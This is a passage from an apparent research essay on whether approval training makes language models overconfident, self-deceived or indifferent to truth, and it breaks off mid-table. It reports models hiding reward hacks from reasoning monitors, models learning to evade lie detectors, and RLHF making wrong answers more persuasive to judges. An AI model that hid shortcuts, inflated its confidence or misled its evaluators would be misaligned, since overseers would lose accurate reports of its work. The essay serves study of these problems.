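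An agent that is indifferent to the truth may do even better. It does not internally represent its claim as false, so a grader who looks for signs of lying is no more likely to catch it than to catch the sincere agent. It also avoids the loss $d$, because it does not rely on its own claim afterwards.

| Response to a failure | Lies easier to catch ($p=0.3$, $q=0.1$) | Lies and errors equally hard to catch ($p=q=0.1$) | Closer checks on the work ($p=0.5$, $q=0.3$) |
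|---|---|---|---|
| Admit it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Sincerely believe in success | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Claim success with indifference | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Better lie detection raises only $p$, which makes lying less attractive but leaves the payoff of a sincere error unchanged. Better checking of the work raises both $p$ and $q$, and once $q$ passes 0.16, the sincere agent would have done better to know about its failure and admit it.

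Self-deception earns more approval than indifference only if graders can also catch indifference. With the numbers above, they would have to catch the indifferent agent more than 14% of the time. They might do this by asking follow-up questions or watching whether the agent builds on the code it has called finished. A rater who only ranks several answers to a prompt does neither.

The reward $d$ that an agent loses by holding a false belief may also be close to zero in training. An agent often reports at the end of a task, when it has no steps left in which the belief could cause mistakes. Training then does little to discourage the belief, but it also does little to favor it over indifference, because the belief guides no further action that a grader could reward.

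### What graders can detect

In the human theory, lies are easier to catch than errors because liars look nervous or struggle to keep the truth and the story apart. People who rate a language model's answers can't see a face or hear a voice. A rater who reads only the answer will catch a lie and an identically worded sincere error equally often, so $p=q$, and lying beats self-deception whenever a false belief does any harm to the one who holds it. Von Hippel and Trivers also count more lenient punishment for honest mistakes among the benefits of self-deception, but such a rater can't offer it without being able to tell a mistake from a lie.

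Developers can make $p$ and $q$ differ by checking more than the final answer. Many models write out their reasoning first, and a lying model might write there that the code fails. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then catch lies more often than sincere errors. A lie detector that reads the model's internal activity could have the same effect. Carlsmith's argument therefore applies best to training that uses such tools, and only weakly to the original form of RLHF, in which raters compared finished answers.

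Hendrycks also describes a kind of deception that needs no false belief. Volkswagen installed software that adjusted a car's engine during emissions tests so that it polluted less than it did on the road. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that predatory people usually restrain themselves when they might be punished, which is one reason punishment over thousands of generations has not eliminated aggression. Both kinds of deception depend on knowing when someone is watching. Tests of behaviour therefore favour a system that can tell when it is being tested, whereas a system whose beliefs are inspected does better if it believes the good image it presents. Developers who use both methods might get either kind of system, or one that has learned to pass by being honest.

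Sincere errors have another advantage over lies, which does not depend on detection. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, training multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor that depends only on its reward. When a model writes out its reasoning, a sincere false claim and a lie are different outputs. Suppose the starting model fails 1,000 times, sincerely claims success in 50 of those cases, and knowingly lies in one. If raters like both equally, training makes both more common, but the sincere claims remain 50 times as common as the lies. A model could therefore become more overconfident simply because it made more honest mistakes than lies to begin with.

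### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of descendants. Developers usually train one model at a time with gradient descent, an algorithm that calculates which small changes to the model's parameters would raise the reward and then makes them. This process doesn't involve eliminating rival models that have more accurate views of themselves.

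The contrast is less sharp for the model's answers, since reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely, much as selection makes successful animals more numerous. Biologists track such changes with the Price equation:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar{f}},\, z\right) + \text{average change in transmission}$$

Here $z$ is a trait, $f$ is fitness, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. If half of a population has a trait and averages 1.2 offspring each, and the other half averages 0.8, the covariance is 0.1. If offspring inherit the trait faithfully, the share with the trait rises from 50% to 60% in one generation.

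*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning. One test used a simple system with a finite set of actions, so every term could be calculated exactly. The reward depended on each action's quality, and the researchers constructed a separate trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched these changes.

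A flattering belief could spread in the same way. If an agent tends to write the confident reports that raters prefer when it believes its work is finished, training may strengthen that belief along with the wording, even though raters never see the belief. Training could just as well strengthen indifference to whether the report is true, if that indifference goes with the same wording. To find out which, researchers would have to measure both traits directly throughout training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test whether training on approval causes the change.

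The models and training methods that developers compare, copy and abandon also form a population in the ordinary sense. This is closer to what Hendrycks has in mind, with companies copying their rivals' more successful designs. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats training recipes as a population with heritable traits, and warns that further training of a base model can improve a proxy while worsening performance in actual use. If customers preferred models that thought well of themselves, competition might spread the recipes that produce such models. But developers also compare models on tasks with known answers, where overconfidence is less likely to help.

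Gradient descent proceeds by small steps, each of which should raise the reward. Evolution has a similar limitation, which Carlsmith suggests is why it has trouble producing wheels. A model may be unable to become a schemer gradually, because much of the necessary reasoning might bring no reward until it was complete. Carlsmith also cites work by Chris Mingard and collaborators in which training sometimes behaves roughly as if it picked at random from all the models that perform equally well. In that case the path training takes would not matter, but Carlsmith guesses that it does.

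The need for small steps is less of an obstacle to overconfidence than to scheming. A model's estimate of its chance of success can rise from 60% to 65%, and a slightly more assured report might get a slightly better rating. But training could also improve the rating by making the model's wording more confident without changing its estimate. Raising the estimate would affect other decisions, such as whether to run another check, and some of those changes would reduce reward. Which change training makes depends on how closely the model's words and estimates are connected inside the network, which cannot be inferred from the payoff model.

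### Deception as a part of fitness

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a situation in which AI systems design their successors and people decide which successors receive computing resources. In animals, mutations are small and random, but an AI system could design a successor that has little in common with itself. Fitness in the model is the amount of computing resources that people allocate to a system's descendants. Harris considers the case where it has two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators:

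$$f = f_{\text{capability}} + f_{\text{deception}}$$

In Harris's model, fitness is the sum of capability and deception. The two evolve independently, so a deceptive system is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, whose descendants are all identical copies. Under these assumptions, average fitness approaches the highest level that any lineage can reach, though without assumptions like these fitness can fall towards zero. Selection maximises capability and deception together, because their sum can reach its maximum only if both do.

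If human judgement decides which systems reproduce, systems gain an advantage from appearing useful, whether or not they are. Harris suggests basing the decision on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. Systems could still exploit flaws in the scoring, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people.

The model does not represent beliefs, so it applies to deception of any kind. A system that fools its evaluators has the same fitness whether it is lying, indifferent or sincerely mistaken. Self-deception also fits poorly with the model's assumption that capability and deception are independent, since a system that misjudges its own work will probably do some of that work worse. If deception reduces capability, a system may not be able to maximise both, and selection could favour a compromise or no self-deception at all. Harris acknowledges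 that the model is extremely simplified and leaves out how systems communicate with each other and respond to human behaviour.

### When approval rewards modesty or accuracy

Even if raters usually like confidence, they can also reward a model for admitting limits, apologising for mistakes and deferring to users. A user who has just watched a program crash will probably prefer an agent that agrees there is a problem. Suppose such a user would catch a false claim of success half the time. With the payoffs above, an agent that sincerely believed its code worked and defended it would expect to lose 1.7, while an indifferent agent could agree with the user and lose nothing.

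An agent that meets both trusting and suspicious users therefore gets the most approval by adjusting its claims to each user, and a firm belief in its own success would make this harder. According to the Redwood essay, models typically admit unfinished work as soon as a user asks about it. That behavior fits this kind of flexibility better than a firm false belief, although the question may also have prompted the models to check their work.

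Training rewards accuracy more directly when a program can check the task. If the program runs the code and assigns the reward, the agent's opinion of the code earns nothing by itself, but knowing about a fault gives the agent a chance to fix it. Suppose an agent that knows its code has failed can fix the fault 40% of the time and earn the full reward of 1. That knowledge is worth 0.4 on average, more than the 0.3 that self-deception earned in the first case. Training on such tasks should make a model's beliefs about its own code more accurate, at least for the kinds of fault that the tests cover.

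Training is more likely to reward a model's false beliefs about its own alignment. Graders can't simply run a program to check whether a model's motives are good, so they would rarely catch a sincere error about them, and $q$ is low. The loss $d$ is probably low as well, because a model that is wrong about its motives can still write good code and answer questions correctly. If developers penalised every sign that a model was lying about its motives, $p$ would rise, and a sincere false belief would receive more reward than a lie.

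Even when the claims are about itself, a model can easily learn indifference to the truth instead of a false belief. It can write "I want to help people" because assistants in its training data write such sentences, without having any belief about its own motives. A lie detector that looks for a conflict between the model's statements and its beliefs would find none.

### When training penalises admissions

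Google analysed reward hacks in a training run that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the intended task. A model that loses reward for writing about a shortcut can avoid the loss by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

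If those features fairly measure how often the model hacked, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the wording alone would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the amount of text about hacks stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, and so that training can teach a model to stop recording something unfavourable about its own conduct.

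The figures do not show that the model's beliefs changed. It may have recognised the shortcuts and left them out of its reasoning, or described them in words that the count did not include. It may have used them out of habit, without classifying them at all. Or it may have come to regard them as legitimate solutions, which would be a false belief in its own favour. Any of these would produce fewer words about hacking and more silent hacks. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity, or test whether it still relied on a hacked solution when a later step required a real one.

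Training against lie detectors leaves the same uncertainty. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that it can make models more honest or teach them to deceive without setting off the detector. A model might escape detection because it has come to believe its own false statements, or because it still has accurate beliefs but has learned to make its lies look like honest answers. The detector cannot distinguish these cases after training has rewarded the model for passing it. Researchers would need a measure of belief that played no part in the training, which is one reason to follow Carlsmith's advice and reserve some detectors for testing.

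## How approval training raises expressed confidence

Raters who compare two finished answers can see how sure a model sounds but not what it believes. If they favour answers that sound sure, RLHF will make a model sound surer, whether or not its beliefs change. Researchers have looked for this effect in raters' choices, reward models' scores and trained models' answers.

### From raters to the trained model

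Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets of preferred and rejected answers for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" and hedges such as "I'm not sure". Raters chose plain statements 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

A reward model trained on these datasets penalised hedging heavily. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatic answers 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged answers corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater prefers the plain one. Real raters had a much weaker preference, but the answers they compared also differed in content, while the test answers differed mainly in how sure they sounded.

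In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on sample exchanges hedged more often than they expressed certainty, but the RLHF version expressed certainty more often. A model can also convey confidence by leaving out hedges. In a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

Raters may have a good reason to mark down hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to indicate how sure they were, 53% of the emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater with no time to check an answer can sensibly treat a hedge as a warning. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI system's wrong answers when it did not hedge them, and 34% when it did. Hedging is therefore useful to readers, but a model rewarded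 for acceptance would learn to stop doing it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters were also less likely to notice factual errors and inconsistencies in assertive answers.

Newer reward models still have the bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model in a public ranking. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it wasn't hedged. When the right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers then found the direction in each model's internal activity that separated hedged from direct answers, and removed it. Afterwards, the models favoured hedged answers on questions they had got wrong and direct answers on questions they had got right. So they did contain some information about their own uncertainty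 that the bias had masked.

### One answer with two confidence scores

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that stated confidence affects reward model scores independently of content. The researchers took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models, in which one answer is better than the other, and added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. In some comparisons the two answers were identical except for this number, which was between 7 and 10 in one copy and between 0 and 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low number and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they had without any numbers.

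Leng and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after RLHF. The scores covered a wide range before training and clustered at the top of the scale afterwards. The same happened with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on raters' choices without a separate reward model.

They proposed two corrections, named after PPO, the algorithm that commonly carries out the last step of RLHF. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair: the preferred answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$, each with a high confidence score $h$ and a low one $l$. Training minimises

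$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers, and the second to favour low confidence on rejected ones.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With $s$ for the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

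$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 2. An answer that scores 3 earns 3.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 2.4 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 at 90% and 1.6 at 20%.

Neither correction requires knowing which answers are true. This makes both easy to apply, but it also ties the model's confidence to what raters like. A persuasive wrong answer that scored above average would still get a higher reward if the model stated it confidently.

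Leng and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On school mathematics problems, PPO-M reduced a Llama model's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with the ordinary reward model. On common-sense questions, calibration error was 17.3% after ordinary PPO, 12.1% after PPO-M and 4.6% after PPO-C. Scores on a general test of conversation hardly changed.

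The paper's evidence that ordinary RLHF harms calibration is weaker. Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse, but for the Llama model, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons because accuracy usually rose. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On this assumption, the Llama model's confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, but by only 0.2 to 2.3 points. On the mathematics problems, when it wrote out its reasoning, its confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6% while its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, so it became more confident but less overconfident. For the other model, Mistral-7B, calibration error rose in five of six comparisons without written reasoning, each time by less than 2 points.

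### Calibration before and after training

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from the probability it gives to each possible answer, without asking how confident it is. The best-known comparison of this kind is in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that OpenAI found later training, including RLHF, made calibration worse even where accuracy improved.

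An earlier experiment suggests that such damage can be easy to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model looked badly calibrated after RLHF, but a single adjustment largely fixed this on several tasks. The adjustment, called temperature, divides the model's raw scores by a constant (here 2.5) before turning them into probabilities. This makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which answer the model ranks first. With two possible answers, for example, a probability of 99% becomes 86%. RLHF had exaggerated the differences between answers, but the model still had much of the information it needed to tell strong answers from weak ones. The paper warns that more intensive training might do damage that temperature cannot repair.

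*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one Mistral model, measuring confidence by how often repeated answers agreed in meaning. The version trained on sample exchanges and then also with DPO was significantly miscalibrated. The base model and a version trained only on sample exchanges were better calibrated. Because the three versions share a starting point, this is better evidence about cause than a comparison between unrelated models.

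Other studies found less harm from approval training. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attempt to worsen a model's calibration by rewarding sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). Despite the paper's title, calibration error rose by only 0.006, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), DPO itself reduced overconfidence because the researchers built pairs in which the preferred version stated its confidence more accurately. Preference training therefore does not have to inflate confidence, since its effect depends on which answers are preferred.

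*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a strong enough penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the loss of calibration if the starting model is well calibrated.

Rewards other than approval can also produce overconfidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that training that rewards only correct answers worsens calibration too. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn no reward, a model loses nothing by guessing confidently. Developers use both kinds of reward, which makes it harder to attribute current models' overconfidence to approval.

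### Persuading people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF can raise human approval of a model's work without improving the work. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained one model on a general reward model and another on a reward model made for the task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. In the programming task, they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

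Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
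| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it directly compares how persuasive the wrong answers were. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, and its faulty programs could still pass the tests the judges wrote.

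Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, which left the model little chance to learn to answer correctly. The reward models were never given the stories at all, so they could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

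When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering, RLHF raised its accuracy from 49% to about 70%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped back to near chance, though the reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. They reran only the reading task with the general reward model, and did not repeat the study with human judges. Wen and colleagues reply that cutting the text imitates the conditions of real raters, who lack the time to check long documents. That fairly describes some rating work, but their figures provide little evidence about how often RLHF misleads people when the model and the raters have the information they need.

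The flaw makes the experiment more useful for another purpose, showing that models can become more persuasive while their beliefs stay the same. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model that picks B for nearly every story is not expressing a belief about the story. Training could still improve its arguments for B, because the reward model scored how convincing they were. If a model writes several arguments for the same answer and training reinforces the most convincing one, its arguments get better even if its opinion of the answer doesn't change.

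Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour in another model almost perfectly (AUROC 99.3%). It did little better than guessing on their own models. This fits the view that these models were not lying, but the probe may have failed to transfer to a different kind of falsehood.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can pay a model for stating the right confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this by combining correctness with a penalty for misjudged confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the reward, where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence:

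$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probabilities. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the model states its true chance of success. A model with a 60% chance gets 0.36 on average if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. The first term grows with $p$, so the model still gains by finding better answers.

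Small changes to the formula can remove this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between $q$ and $a$, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best to claim 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two recently proposed rewards under which honest confidence may not earn the most. Even a sound formula may be hard to learn from. *Think Through Uncertainty* calls Brier rewards weak and brittle for long answers, because differences in what the answers claim overwhelm differences in calibration. Researchers continue to build on the approach. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, combines the Brier score with confidence statements that the model makes during its reasoning.

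These rewards require someone to know the right answer. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) avoids this requirement by using the model's own output probabilities to rank its answers. Calibration improved on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without a loss of accuracy.

Recent models can state useful confidence even without extra training for it. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (September 2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions and excluded one disputed question from the results. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. The Llama model that Leng and colleagues tested scored between 0.49 and 0.68 before and after ordinary RLHF, though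 on different questions. Sonnet made only eight errors and DeepSeek nine, so the new figures are imprecise, and the study did not compare the models with versions that had skipped approval training.

The numbers also depended on how the researchers asked. Rewording the question without changing its meaning moved stated confidence in the same answers by 4 to 8 points on average. When asked separately for the chance that its answers were right, DeepSeek gave an average of 77.6%, although 90.9% were correct. DeepSeek underrated its answers in reply to this question but was nearly accurate in reply to another, so it does not obviously have one fixed, flattering opinion of them.

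Mistakes in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because a confident correct answer that is marked wrong counts as a confident error. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found that seven were correct answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong.

### Which of the four tests this evidence meets

The evidence is strongest on cause. Raters give hedged answers lower scores, reward models penalize hedging more sharply, and Leng's comparison of identical answers shows that the confidence statement alone can raise the reward. Most comparisons of the same model before and after training find that it expresses more confidence afterward. These comparisons do not show that approval causes most of the overconfidence in current models, because rewards for correct answers can also cause it. The error usually passes the test of direction, since it makes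 the model's answers look better than they are.

Few of these experiments test whether the raised confidence is specific to a model's own answers, because few ask the model about anyone else's. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites one relevant finding, that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. But it attributes this to the conversational format, and a model could tend to stand by its earlier statements without having a high opinion of itself.

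None of the experiments shows that a model believes the confidence it expresses, because they measured wording, stated numbers and output probabilities but never gave the model a decision that depended on whether its answer was right. The success of the temperature adjustment suggests that a model can keep fairly accurate information about how likely it is to be right even when its output probabilities are inflated. Being too sure of the capital of Mauritania is also an error about Mauritania, and a model can make it without holding any general belief about its own ability.

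## Whether trained statements become beliefs

A model that often writes "Fixed" about its code may have come to treat the code as working, or it may only have learned to write the word. To tell these apart, researchers need a way to decide what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use a practical definition, in which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. This definition leaves open whether the system experiences anything. Under it, no single statement can establish a belief, so researchers look at how a model answers related questions, what it chooses, and what information its internal activity contains.

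### Consistent answers

A model that believes something should say so however the question is worded, and should use the belief when nobody mentions it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and had another model argue with it for four turns. When they only stated the false claim in persuasive instructions, the model used it in its work but often gave it up when challenged. When they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents written as if the claim were true, it usually defended the claim.

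Some of these trained beliefs held in one situation but not in another. One model was trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the law. Coding agents that admit unfinished work as soon as a user asks could have a similarly shallow belief that the work is finished.

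Smith and colleagues describe a related problem, that a prompt can change what a model believes. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In more theatrical scenarios, such as playing a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, Gemini almost always returned to its own identity once told it could stop role-playing. They conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, while the scenarios had given it a role to play. A researcher who assumed that Gemini had one fixed belief about its identity would count its false claims in both cases as lies.

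Consistency is weakest as evidence when a model may be lying, because a competent liar also gives the same answer every time.

### Choices that depend on the belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one number could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same uncertain fact. They used three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases per setting. Three were about how likely the fact was, and 13 required a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at stated odds.

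If $z$ is the model's belief, expressed as a probability, the chance that it takes an action is

$$\Pr(\text{action}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z})}}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the model responds to one question, and $\beta$ must be positive so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. For example, with $\beta=2$ and $\alpha=1.39$, the model takes the action 50% of the time when its belief is 1/3 and 80% of the time when its belief is 1/2.

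For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers correctly ordered the rest in 80% to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. They often required more certainty before acting when the decision was framed as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, which gives some support to studies that simply ask a model how confident it is.

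None of the three settings involved questions about a model's own work, where training may have rewarded a flattering answer. The beliefs also varied between runs. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before giving a probability, about half the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came first. A coding agent's belief that its code works might therefore change from one session to the next.

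Choices are also hard to interpret without knowing what the chooser wants. Smith and colleagues note that observers can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of its drives, such as hunger, but nobody is sure what drives a language model has, if any. An agent that skips a final check may think its code works, or it may give no weight to whether the code works. Making the consequences of failure more serious could help distinguish these cases, since only an agent that gives weight to the result would respond to the change. The problem is worse in a plain conversation, where the model's choices consist only of more text.

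### What internal activity shows

A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. Researchers might use one to check whether a coding agent's internal activity encodes that its code fails. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes calling an internal pattern a belief only if it is accurate, coherent, and uniform across subjects, and the model uses it. Coherence alone is not enough, because many patterns inside a network could roughly obey the rules of probability.

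The hardest condition to check is whether the model uses the information. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key and unlock a door in a small maze described in text. Before the model began reasoning, a probe detected whether it had the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy in situations not used to train the probe. The model still made poor moves. In three failures described in the paper, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to walk into it.

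Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's decisions by copying part of the written reasoning from one decision into another, and the model's choice followed the copied text. Editing its internal activity during reasoning gave them much less control. A probe can therefore find accurate information that has little influence on what the model does. Pinker's definition of self-deception requires that the accurate representation also keep the deceiver in touch with reality, so finding the information "this code fails" inside an agent would not be enough to meet it.

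### Why a lie detector cannot confirm sincerity

If probes could reliably detect lies, a false statement that passed the test would probably be a sincere error or a statement made without regard for the truth. But to measure a detector's reliability, researchers need models that definitely believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe the claim, or may have acquired a reflex that involves no belief about the sky. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

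Cooney and colleagues then built 13 models that provide better evidence of hidden beliefs. One believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, its reasoning mentions that the user is female and it chooses feminine word endings. It answers that it has no information when the user asks about gender directly. In situations unlike those in training, the versions built on Qwen 3.6 acted on their belief about gender 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those built on Qwen 3.5.

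The researchers tested three detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities. On lies that a prompt had asked for, their median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the 13 trained models, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs and had discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. They acknowledge that the method is circular, because confirming a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can only include lies that leave some detectable sign.

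A negative result from a lie detector can be weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose a detector flags 30% of lies and 1% of sincere errors, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.65. If lies and sincere errors are equally common, a false statement that the detector does not flag still has a 41% chance of being a lie. The failed probe in the study by Wen and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that their persuasive models were not lying. The opposite mistake is also possible. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that probes looking for inner conflict can miss a model trained with justifications for its conduct.

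### When claims move and the estimate does not

Researchers can also compare a model's claims with its own estimate of the truth, before and after approval training. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did this with a measure based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which he defined as speech produced with indifference to the truth. They put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, $p$. Another language model read the tested model's ordinary answer and recorded whether it claimed that the statement was true ($y=1$) or false ($y=0$). The Bullshit Index is

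$$\text{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, $\mu_0$ is its average belief in those it claims are false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of its claims that are "true".

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% to four statements. If it asserts the two likely statements and denies the two unlikely ones, $r$ is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it asserts the 90% and 10% statements and denies the other two, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are equal and the index is 1. If it asserts only the two unlikely statements, $r$ is −0.95 and the index is again 0.05, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do.

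Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models as shop assistants, before and after RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction. The assistant had a list of product features. The customer could see only the prices, and asked about one feature. The researchers varied the list's entry for that feature of the cheapest product. These are the results for Llama-3-8b.

| Entry for the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
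|---|---|---|
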